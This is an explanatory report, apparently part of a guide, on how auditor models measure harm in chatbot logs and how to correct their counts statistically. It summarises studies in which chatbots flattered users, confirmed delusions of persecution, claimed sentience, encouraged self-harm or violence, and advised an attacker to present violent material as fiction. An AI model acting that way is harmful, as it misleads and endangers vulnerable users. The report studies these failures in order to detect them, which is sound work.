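Web pages can be wrong, and several pages that repeat the same mistake may have copied it from one place. For medicines, the pharmacy's auditor should consult official leaflets and a maintained database of drug interactions before it searches the open web. This wouldn't help with claims that those sources don't cover.

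A correct page can also mislead the auditor if it is newer than the conversation. If a user had asked a chatbot for Astra's hallucination rate at about 5:20 p.m. on launch day, the chatbot could have looked at OpenAI's announcement and answered 2 percent. An auditor that opened the same page the next evening would have found 4.2 percent and marked the answer false.

Forlini could reconstruct the changes because an internet archive had saved copies of the page. An auditor can do the same if it knows the date and time of the conversation. A company that stores the pages its chatbot reads doesn't need to reconstruct them. The auditor can then label the answer as faithful to its source and separately note that the source later changed. For advice that people may still be following, such as a dose, the pharmacy should also check old replies against the newest information.

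### Private facts

An auditor model can't use a web search to check whether the customer's refill is ready. It would need the pharmacy's order records as they stood when the chatbot replied. Giving the auditor those records makes the check simple, but it also gives the auditor access to more personal data. If the records aren't available, the auditor should label the claim "unsure", and the company should report the share of unsure claims instead of counting them as true.

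Removing personal details can also create false alarms. OpenAI saw an apparent rise in fabricated facts with GPT-5.5, but suspects that its de-identification process caused some of the flags. For example, if a program deletes a doctor's name from the customer's message but misses it in the reply, the auditor could think the chatbot invented the doctor. Telling the auditor what kinds of detail the program removes should help, as should removing them consistently from the whole conversation.

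### True claims that mislead

A man on warfarin asks a chatbot what he can take for back pain. It replies that ibuprofen relieves it, that shops sell ibuprofen without a prescription, and that most adults take it without trouble. An auditor that only checks whether each claim is true would give this reply a perfect score, even though following it could put him in hospital.

An auditor that checks only listed claims will miss the omitted warning however much it searches, because the warning isn't on the list. It also has to check whether the reply left out anything this user needed to know. The drug interaction database can supply much of that information. The auditor can look up the serious interactions for every medicine named in the conversation and check that the reply mentioned each one.

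HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, grades each reply against criteria written for that conversation, so it can penalise a missing warning. It also tends to favour long replies, which have more chances to meet the criteria. OpenAI now corrects for this by deducting 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. A pharmacy that audits for omissions needs a similar limit, or its chatbot may learn to add so many minor warnings that the important one is hard to find.

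Nobody can write criteria for each of millions of stored conversations, but pharmacists could write them for common subjects such as drug combinations, pregnancy and children's doses. On other subjects, the auditor would have to judge what a reply left out without written criteria. These judgements would be less reliable than its verdicts on listed claims, so a pharmacist should read a sample of them.

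## What signs of harm can be read from a transcript?

A transcript can show that a user is frightened, isolated or thinking about suicide, and it can show whether the chatbot responded well. It rarely shows what happened to the user afterwards. Most published figures on harm therefore count warning signs, but readers can easily mistake these figures for counts of people harmed.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

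Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations with Claude on Claude.ai from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic. They wanted to know how often the chatbot "disempowers" people, meaning that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

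A log seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers had a model rate the potential for three kinds of harm. Reality distortion potential is the risk that the user comes away with a false picture of the world. The second scale covers users who let the chatbot make their moral judgements, such as whether a husband is a bad person. The third covers users who let it make their decisions or write their personal messages. Four more scales cover conditions that might make the harm more likely: treating the chatbot as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability.

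Every scale has the same four levels. For two of the scales, they mean roughly this:

| Level | Reality distortion potential | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| None | The chatbot gives accurate information and corrects mistakes | The user is stable and has support |
| Mild | It flatters the user or lets a small error pass | The user is under some stress but coping |
| Moderate | It supports a doubtful belief or gives biased information | The user is in acute distress or a major upheaval |
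| Severe | It confirms a delusion or makes facts up | The user is in an acute crisis or may be in danger |

The rating also depends on how often the problem occurs, how confident the chatbot sounds, whether the user pushes back and how much is at stake. In one example of a severe case from the rating instructions, a user plans to invest their life savings because they think the phases of the moon predict the price of Bitcoin, and the chatbot encourages them. A single bad answer can count as moderate if it concerns health or safety, so the pharmacy chatbot's claim about ibuprofen and warfarin would probably be rated at least moderate.

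Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first read all the conversations and discarded those that had little to do with the subject, such as purely technical ones. It kept 110,233, or about 7 percent. It also discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the study can't be used to count people planning to hurt someone else.

The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining conversations on all seven scales. If it found moderate or severe potential for harm, it also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. Models grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, which let the researchers study patterns without reading anyone's chats.

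Opus rated 0.076 percent of the sample, or about 1,140 conversations, as having severe reality distortion potential. Severe ratings on the scales for moral judgements and actions were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. If the same rates applied to a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe reality distortion potential and about 300,000 would show severe vulnerability.

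Opus rated about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having at least moderate potential for some kind of harm, and about 5 percent of those about health. The rate was under 1 percent for software development, which made up about 40 percent of the traffic. A company whose staff can read only a few thousand conversations should probably not spread them evenly across subjects.

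When the chatbot distorted reality, it tended to do so by agreeing too readily with users, and seldom by inventing facts. In one group of severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and the chatbot answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". It also made confident claims about what other people were thinking or feeling. Users had typically asked for this kind of confirmation, and they built on it when they got it.

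In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up than average on all three scales. This doesn't prove that people prefer the harmful parts, because the ratings applied to whole conversations, which may also have contained good advice. It is also unknown how the same users would have rated a more cautious chatbot.

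### How well did the ratings match a person's?

To test Opus, Sharma and colleagues had one person rate 50 conversations on the seven scales, 350 ratings in all. Opus chose the same level as the person 74.3 percent of the time and came within one level 96.3 percent of the time. The body of the paper reports only that over 95 percent of ratings fell within one level. The rate of exact matches appears in an appendix.

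Coming within one level of the right answer is easy on a scale with only four levels. An auditor that rated every conversation "mild" would do so unless the right answer was "severe". By the study's figures, it would count as accurate on more than 99.9 percent of ordinary traffic for reality distortion. It would have done worse on the test set, which contained extra severe cases, but the measure is still too lenient for a study whose main results are counts of severe conversations, because a one-level mistake between "moderate" and "severe" changes those counts.

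The researchers had good reason to add severe cases, since a random sample of 50 conversations would probably have included none with severe reality distortion potential. But the test is little help in estimating how often Opus mistakenly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. The 1,140 severe cases are about 1 percent of the conversations that Haiku passed on. If Opus wrongly rated 1 in 100 of those conversations as severe, its mistakes alone could account for the whole figure, and 50 conversations are too few to rule this out. The group summaries describe plenty of serious trouble, which suggests that many of the ratings were correct, but the summaries depend on Opus's own descriptions of the conversations.

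All 50 test conversations were in English, although people use Claude in many languages. Only one person rated them, so the test couldn't measure how often two raters would agree.

Sharma and colleagues tested Haiku's screening separately by having both Haiku and Opus read 5,000 conversations. Haiku discarded 12 percent of the conversations to which Opus gave at least one moderate or severe rating, and it kept severe cases more reliably than mild ones. That loss is reasonable for a step that removed 78 percent of the test conversations. But the reference labels were Opus's ratings, so if both models missed a crisis, the test counted the conversation as correctly discarded.

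Some of the errors are easy to recognise. The scale for treating the chatbot as an authority flagged computer code containing comments such as "Problem solved, my master". It also flagged users who demanded that Claude call *them* master, the reverse of what the scale was meant to detect. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge such errors and advise against treating their rates as precise estimates.

### Counting users instead of conversations

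*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Five looked for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 looked for narrower signs, such as the chatbot calling the user by a pet name, and ran only if a related broad classifier had detected its theme. The researchers checked each classifier against only a small set of internal examples, so the validation is limited, and they present the results as a description of general patterns.

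The closest analysis covered about 6,000 people who used ChatGPT's voice mode heavily. Most of them almost never set off most of the classifiers. The top tenth set them off regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations. An average over all conversations would have hidden this small group, which is probably the one a company should worry about most.

OpenAI later published estimates for all its users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for October 2025:

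| Possible sign | Users active in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent was at least 1.2 million people and 0.07 percent was at least 560,000. Some people belong in more than one row, so adding the rows would count them more than once. In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

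OpenAI calls these its best current estimates and warns that they may change materially. The announcement doesn't give the detection system's precision or recall, and OpenAI says in a footnote that catching enough of the real cases means accepting some false positives. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, but they were judging whether ChatGPT's replies were good, so their agreement isn't evidence that the system correctly identified users in crisis.

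We can't tell from OpenAI's 0.15 percent and Anthropic's one in 300 which chatbot has more users in trouble, because OpenAI's figure is a share of users and Anthropic's is a share of conversations. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week, and one of them mentions a suicide plan in one conversation. That is 0.1 percent of users but only 0.01 percent of conversations. The figures also cover different problems, since severe vulnerability, as Sharma and colleagues define it, includes other dangers such as an abusive partner.

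OpenAI's later updates are mainly about how well its models respond. The October 2025 announcement had already estimated that a new version of GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65 to 80 percent. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that newer models followed OpenAI's policies in about 99 percent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model. If these gains hold up in real use, they should help people in crisis, but the figures don't measure whether the number of such people has gone up or down.

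### Logs from people who say they were harmed

Researchers can also start with people who report harm and then examine what the chatbot wrote to them. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected logs from 19 such users, some through a support group called the Human Line Project. The logs contained 391,562 messages. The team read samples of them and drew up 28 labels, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "chatbot claims to be sentient". A small Gemini model then scored every message from 0 to 10 on how well each relevant label fitted, with the three previous messages as context.

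The researchers compared the model's labels with their own on 560 messages, and the labels matched 77.9 percent of the time. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.57 between the model and the researchers and only slightly higher, at 0.61, among the researchers themselves. The model's performance varied greatly between labels, and it agreed with people hardly more often than chance on whether the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

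Two of the researchers also read every message that the model had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages (85 percent), but only 82 of the 133 violent ones (62 percent). The team also reviewed all the transcripts by hand, but apart from small random samples, it didn't systematically check the messages that the model hadn't flagged, so it's unknown how many suicidal or violent messages the model missed.

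After a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56 percent of cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. Moore and colleagues give two figures for how often the chatbots encouraged users who expressed violent thoughts, 17 percent in one place and 33 percent in another. Even the lower figure is alarming, though both are based on only 82 messages.

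Flattery and claims of sentience were common in these logs. But Moore and colleagues had excluded logs that didn't appear to show delusions and had no comparison group of unharmed users, so they don't offer their labels as a way to tell a delusional conversation from a healthy one. Plenty of people flirt with a chatbot or discuss its consciousness without losing touch with reality.

Surveys can add what happened outside the chat, which a chat log might not contain. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 written accounts that the Human Line Project had gathered from users and their relatives, partners and friends. About a third described the breakdown of a relationship and about a sixth the loss of a job. Some described hospital admissions, and four reported a suicide.

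People who knew the user were 38 percentage points more likely than users themselves to report that the user had lost insight into their condition. Relatives may notice what the user can't, though they may also be more likely to report the worst cases. An auditor model has only the user's own account, which is a serious limitation when the harm affects the user's judgement.

These accounts are unverified and come from people who chose to report harm, so Morrin and colleagues caution against using them to estimate how common the harm is or to show that chatbots caused it. Pairs of raters with clinical experience agreed only 71 percent of the time on whether an account described delusions (kappa 0.52), so an auditor model is unlikely to match every human rater.

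### What the log leaves out

A log ends when the user stops typing, so it can't show what the user did next. Harm can also build up over many conversations. Moore and colleagues' 19 participants had an average of about 250 conversations each, and half of the conversations contained 14 messages or fewer. Sharma and colleagues rated each conversation separately, so someone who asked Claude to settle one personal decision a day for a year might have received 365 mild ratings. Phang and colleagues avoided this problem by linking each classifier's answers to a user's internal ID without storing the text for their study. They found that a small group of heavy users became more emotional with ChatGPT over time, but couldn't tell whether the chatbot or some event in the users' lives was responsible.

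Suppose a pharmacy customer writes on Monday that she can't see the point of going on, and on Thursday opens a new chat to cancel all her repeat prescriptions. Thursday's chat looks like routine paperwork to an auditor model given only that chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries" for such cases. These are short factual notes that a model writes about earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time if a serious risk arises. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread over several conversations, the notes improved the rate of safe replies by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm and 52 percent for harm to others.

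An auditor model could use the same kind of notes, but they would have to be accurate. OpenAI's notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistaken note about suicidal thoughts would affect how the system treats the user in every later conversation until the note expires.

Role-play can cause both false alarms and missed harm. One group of conversations that Opus rated moderately vulnerable consisted of long stories about characters who harmed themselves or had panic attacks. Only two users briefly mentioned their own distress or said they were using the story to work through trauma. Most of the others were probably just writing fiction. But an auditor can't safely ignore everything that looks like fiction, because one of Moore and colleagues' participants began by writing stories with the chatbot and came to believe that it was a living version of one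 of the characters. ChatGPT also advised the Tumbler Ridge attacker to present violent material as fiction.

Crises are hardest to detect when the user never mentions them or mentions them only indirectly. Moore and colleagues point out that there are many euphemisms for suicide. Even when the signs appear in the transcript, a classifier may underestimate how serious they are. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says this was usually why its system failed to block content it should have blocked.

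Still, a chat log sometimes contains things the user told nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who, before she died, confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother knew about the anxiety and poor sleep but attributed them to job hunting. In a case like hers, an auditor model could have more information than the family did.

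### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues explain potential harm by comparing it to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and knows far more about the illness, so he or she could always do harm, but a good doctor uses that position to help. Similarly, a chatbot that writes someone's break-up message may be helping them say what they already wanted to say.

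Some of the conversations that Opus flagged show how broad the idea of potential is. In one group of about 50, rated moderate on the scale for actions, people asked for finished news articles that would pass as human writing. These users seem to have got what they asked for, and if anyone was harmed, it was probably their readers.

Opus counted harm as actual only if the user wrote something that pointed to it. Some users reported that they had cut off a relationship or confronted supposed conspirators because of a false belief. Others regretted sending a message that Claude had written for them. Opus found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048 percent of all conversations, or about 720, and signs of regretted actions in 0.018 percent, or about 270. It found no cases of actual harm to moral judgement.

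About 7,200 conversations in the study had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, and about 13,200 had it for action distortion. Very roughly, one in ten of the first group and one in 50 of the second contained a sign of actual harm. Sharma and colleagues think their counts of actual harm are probably lower bounds, because users may not notice the harm or may not return to the chatbot to complain about it. They may well be right, but the counts could also be too high. The researchers tested this part of the system on only a handful of examples, and regretting a message doesn't prove that sending it was a mistake.

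Looking for regret also misses the people who are most deeply deceived. Most users with signs of actual reality distortion still believed what the chatbot had told them, and some thanked it. In the sample of rated conversations, this group also gave more thumbs-up than average, so a company that measured harm by user satisfaction would have counted these conversations as successes.

### Are the counts useful without outcomes?

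Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, argues that the public knows little about how chatbots affect people's minds, in large part because technology companies are deliberately secretive. Publishing percentages like OpenAI's helps, but they don't show whether chatbots help or harm users. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, ChatGPT may have made some of them worse and kept others alive. People in distress also seek out chatbots, so the figure would be above zero even if ChatGPT's replies were perfect.

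Warning signs in transcripts can mislead, as a 28-day trial by Phang and colleagues shows. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT daily and answered questionnaires about their well-being. People assigned personal topics triggered the emotional classifiers more often than those who could talk about anything. With time spent on ChatGPT held constant, they also reported being lonelier at the end, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less prone to problematic use. Someone reading only the transcripts might well have guessed that all three had worsened.

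The trial's outcomes were self-reported, and more than half of the 2,539 people recruited didn't finish. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers didn't randomly assign how long people used ChatGPT, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

Changes over time are hard to interpret too. In the conversations that Claude's users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. New versions of Claude came out around then and may have contributed. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, people may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, which would leave emotional ones as a larger share of the sample.

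The best argument for counting signs of harm without knowing the outcomes is that a company can still act on some of them. A user who describes a suicide plan needs a careful reply whether or not the chatbot contributed to the crisis. Counts can also help a company decide which conversations to examine more closely, such as those about relationships, where rates are high. As with policy compliance, a company can also use counts to compare two versions of its chatbot.

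Sharma and colleagues also found that signs of actual harm were more common in conversations rated as showing more severe vulnerability, attachment or dependence. This suggests that the severity ratings are informative, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the same model made both judgements from the same text, and a dramatic conversation could have raised both.

Moore and colleagues recommend a "healthy uncertainty" about any proportion that comes from a language model, though none of the researchers cited here argues that companies should stop counting. Moore and colleagues also want companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities. Morrin and colleagues want studies that follow users over time.

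Donated logs would make a good test of an existing auditor. Anthropic could run Opus, with the same instructions, on the logs of people who say they were harmed and see how many it rates as severe. It would also need logs from volunteers who report no harm, to measure how often the auditor raises a false alarm. The results would apply mainly to people willing to donate their chats, but they would show how well the ratings match users' own reports of harm.

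The pharmacy could collect outcomes more directly. The pharmacist who reads the flagged conversation about bleeding gums already has a reason to phone the customer, and could record whether he needed treatment. After a few hundred such calls, the company would know roughly how often a flag for bleeding meant someone had been hurt. To learn about the cases the auditor misses, the company would also have to call some customers whose conversations were never flagged.

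## How far can the auditor's counts be trusted?

An auditor model can classify about 99 percent of conversations correctly and still report more than ten times as many harmful ones as there are. Suppose a company stores a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its auditor has a recall of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. The auditor would correctly flag 800 harmful conversations and wrongly flag 9,990 harmless ones, for a total of 10,790.

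| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,790 flagged conversations, 800 were harmful, a precision of 7.4 percent. The flags are still useful for screening, because a reviewer will find one harmful conversation in every 13 or 14 flagged ones, compared with one in every 1,000 without screening. But 10,790 is a very poor estimate of how many conversations were harmful.

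### Working back from flags to harm

A company that knows its auditor's error rates can correct the count. The flags consist of harmful conversations that the auditor caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests:

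true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

Here that is (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), which comes to 0.1 percent, the right answer.

But the company has to measure the false-positive rate, and a small error in that measurement ruins the estimate. If it measured 0.9 percent, the same 10,790 flags would give an estimate of about 0.23 percent, or 2,260 harmful conversations. If it measured 1.1 percent, the estimate would fall below zero. Recall matters far less, since assuming 70 percent instead of 80 would only raise the estimate from 0.10 to 0.11 percent.

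Pinterest has the same problem with images and videos. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. They calculate that when the true share is 0.1 percent, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest therefore words its instructions to the labelling model mainly to avoid false positives. It normally reports the uncorrected share, but applies the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of that share. The auditor above would need the correction under this rule, because its false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of its uncorrected share.

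### How much people have to read

To measure the false-positive rate, people have to read harmless conversations and see how many the auditor flagged. Estimating a rate of 1 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 38,000 conversations (1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001²). At three minutes each, that is 1,900 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The company would then know only that the true share is probably between zero and 0.23 percent.

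Measuring recall, the share of harmful conversations that the auditor flags, requires a sample of harmful conversations, which are hard to find. A reviewer would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 harmful ones, and those 100 would give an estimate of recall accurate only to within about 8 percentage points. Reading about 1,350 flagged conversations would also yield 100 harmful ones, but they can't be used to measure recall because they include none that the auditor missed.

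Common faults can be measured with far fewer human labels than rare ones. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend that anyone publishing a model judge's results correct them with the Rogan-Gladen formula and give a confidence interval that covers uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the sample of conversations. In one of their examples, the judge accepts 30 percent of bad answers and rejects 10 percent of good ones, and about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval of that width would be informative about a fault found in a third of replies, but useless for a harm found in one conversation in a thousand.

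Lee and colleagues also suggest starting with a small pilot and then collecting more labels of whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty. For the rare harm, their formula gives a ratio of about 250 labeled harmless conversations to every harmful one.

The correction may not be worth making. Someone who read 38,000 randomly chosen conversations would find about 38 harmful ones. Counting them would give an estimate of 0.1 percent, give or take 0.03 points, which is four times as precise as using the same readings to correct the auditor's flags. The auditor was meant to replace human review, but checking it is still limited by how many conversations people can read.

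### Getting more from each human label

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, combines many model labels with a few human ones without estimating the auditor's error rates. The auditor labels the whole log, and people label a random sample of it. The company then calculates how far the auditor's rate in the sample is above or below the human rate, and corrects the auditor's rate for the whole log by that difference.

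For example, an auditor finds flattery in 34 percent of a million replies. In a random sample of 1,000 of those replies, it finds flattery in 35 percent, but human readers find it in 30.5 percent. The auditor overstated the share by 4.5 points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all million replies is 29.5 percent.

A later version lets the company decide how heavily to rely on the auditor:

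estimate = human share in sample + λ × (auditor's share in log − auditor's share in sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the auditor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the model's labels are biased. A good choice of λ makes the estimate more precise. If 30 percent of replies are flattering and the auditor correctly labels about 90 percent of both the flattering replies and the others, the best λ is about 0.75, and 1,000 human labels combined with the auditor's labels give an estimate as precise as about 2,500 human labels alone.

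Chen, Lu and colleagues prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it still works when the labelled conversations are a different mix from the ones being measured, as long as the auditor's error rates are the same in both. That advantage matters when a company uses labels from elsewhere. A company auditing its own stored logs can draw its labelled sample from those logs, so it should usually choose prediction-powered inference.

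For the rare harm, though, neither method makes the count reliable. The table shows the 95 percent margin of error around the true figure of 0.1 percent when people read 38,000 conversations and make no mistakes. The first four rows come from Chen and colleagues' formulas or the usual formula for a random sample, and the last row comes from the standard formula for stratified samples.

| Use of the 38,000 human labels | Margin of error |
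|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.13 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±0.10 points |
| Counting the harmful conversations and ignoring the auditor | ±0.032 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±0.031 points |
| Reading flagged conversations more often, then reweighting | ±0.017 points |

The best λ here is only about 0.07, because more than nine flags in ten are wrong. With that λ, the auditor saves only about 6 percent of the reading. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) likewise found only a marginal gain from the tuned method on data where the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. A company can work out the saving before anyone starts reading, using the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) for the number of human labels needed. These formulas reduce to the ordinary ones when the model's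 labels carry no information.

The last row of the table is for stratified sampling, in which the company divides the log into flagged and unflagged conversations, has people read a random sample of each, and weights each result by the size of its group. Flagged conversations are only 1 percent of the log, but readers should spend about a sixth of their time on them because harm is concentrated there. About 11,000 readings chosen this way are as good as 38,000 drawn at random from the whole log. Reading the 11,000 would take one person roughly 14 weeks, which is feasible for a large company, but it covers only one kind of harm.

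Stratifying may make more elaborate methods unnecessary. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted model answers into ten groups by automatic score and had people label a sample from each group in proportion to its size. In their main tests, adding the best simple correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5 percent. But their data were about which answer people preferred and whether a source supported an answer, and neither is a rare event. Proportional sampling would do little to improve a count of harmful conversations, since only 1 percent of the conversations people read would be flagged ones.

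### Rare cases that the auditor misses

Concentrating on the flags can lead the company to underestimate the total. About 9,000 of the 11,000 readings would be of unflagged conversations, and these would include about two of the 200 harmful conversations that the auditor missed. About one time in six, they would include none, and the company would then conclude that the auditor misses nothing, put the total near 800, and report far too narrow a margin of error.

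*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in credit card data, where 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent. The paper compares several ways of estimating the fraud rate from labels for 2.5 percent of the transactions. Three methods used a model's predictions to choose which transactions to label. Their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true rate only 63 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent when the transactions were chosen at random. The likely reason is that the model had given 39 of the frauds a less than 1 percent chance of being fraudulent, so the three methods seldom picked them.

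Pinterest samples items in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score, then reweights the results. In the three policy areas Dobi and colleagues report, this made violating items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. In a simulation, relying much more heavily on the scores made the interval 2.9 times as wide, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result. A chatbot company would do better to oversample flagged conversations moderately and keep reading plenty of unflagged ones.

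The reductions in human labeling reported for newer methods may not carry over to rare harms. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimated the share of misinformation in a set of news headlines using 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the best rival method, but misinformation was common in that set, at 55 percent of headlines.

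### When the human labels are uncertain

All these calculations treat the human verdict as the truth, which is reasonable for some labels and doubtful for others.

For *ShareChat* (2025), two people sorted users' messages by topic and reached a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.70. A small model then matched their agreed labels 82 percent of the time. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether the chatbot had completed the user's task. Their kappa was 0.25, and the auditor model's was 0.29 with one of them and 0.12 with the other. Much of the disagreement between the two people was about conversations with no real task, as when a user writes "Hi" and the chatbot asks what it can do. One tended to call these completed and the other didn't, which a clearer definition of completion would probably have fixed.

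Agreement can also vary widely within a single study. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Two experts had a kappa of 0.91 on whether the chatbot explicitly apologised, but 0.58 across all the labels. The model judge did worst on a four-way label for what happened to the disputed claim, matching the experts in only 44.9 percent of the cases where they agreed with each other. When the researchers reduced the choice to whether the chatbot kept or dropped its claim, the match rose to 85.2 percent. A company that only needs to know whether its chatbot gives in under pressure should use the two-way label.

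*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each conversation turn. On a yes-or-no version of the label, the model judge agreed with them 93 percent of the time when all five gave the same answer, but about 76 percent when only two did. All five agreed on just a quarter of the data. A company that tests its auditor only on clear cases will therefore overestimate the auditor's accuracy on ordinary conversations.

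When a harm is rare, even a slight disagreement between human reviewers can greatly change its measured rate. Suppose one pharmacist judges 1 in every 1,000 conversations harmful and another judges 3 in every 1,000 harmful. The company's "true" figure is then 0.1 or 0.3 percent, depending on whose judgments it uses, with no change in the auditor. Having either pharmacist read more conversations wouldn't settle which figure is right, so the company should publish both or explain how it chose between them.

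Part of the uncertainty comes from deciding what to count. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searched 777,453 conversations for users mistreating chatbots, using a list of hostile phrases and OpenAI's moderation labels for harassment and hate. One or both methods flagged 3.0 percent of users' messages, but the two agreed little more than they would by chance (kappa 0.12). The phrase list caught insults and attempts to override the chatbot's rules. The moderation labels mostly caught requests for offensive material, such as racist jokes, which isn't abuse of the chatbot.

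Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check samples of the flags, and one of the researchers checked some of its verdicts. After removing the estimated false flags, they put mistreatment at 0.90 percent of messages. That is much better than reporting the unadjusted 3.0 percent, but the adjustment doesn't add missed cases. When they checked 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, they found four that they considered missed cases.

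### Errors that no formula corrects

The corrections assume that the auditor is answering a sensible question and that its errors are stable. When Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude conversations through its insights tool, it learned how easy it is to ask a poor question. Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and the tool groups similar answers and describes each group. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) includes Anthropic's advice to the researchers.

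Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. In its made-up example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running and concludes that someone who requested book recommendations dislikes it, since reading is stationary. Even a random sample would give a misleading count unless the question allows "nothing notable" as an answer or a separate classifier first removes the ordinary conversations.

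The labels also tend to make behaviour sound worse than it was. Legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging may be called "overconfidence". Anthropic attributes this partly to Claude's own tendency to name an issue and partly to the tool's instructions, which encourage it to describe harmful behaviour clearly. This makes sense for a tool meant to discover new problems, since a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm but can't investigate a problem the tool never reported. However, it makes counts unreliable, and two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Anthropic advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is and recommends fixed categories instead.

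Anthropic also warns against citing accuracy figures for the wrong kind of label. When it first tested the tool by hand, about 3 percent of conversations didn't clearly fit the description of their group. But that test covered only conversation topics, not how the model behaved or how the user felt. The gap between topic labels and task-completion labels in the chat-log studies suggests that the tool would have been less accurate on those questions.

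Human labels are expensive, so a study may rely on an earlier validation of its classifiers instead of doing its own. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) did no manual check because its classifiers came from earlier research on ChatGPT that had validated them. The study lists this as a limitation. The risk is smaller than it would be for signs of harm, because the labels covered topics, users' intentions and whether a conversation was about work. Even so, manually checking a hundred conversations would have taken only about five hours.

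### Comparing two versions of a chatbot

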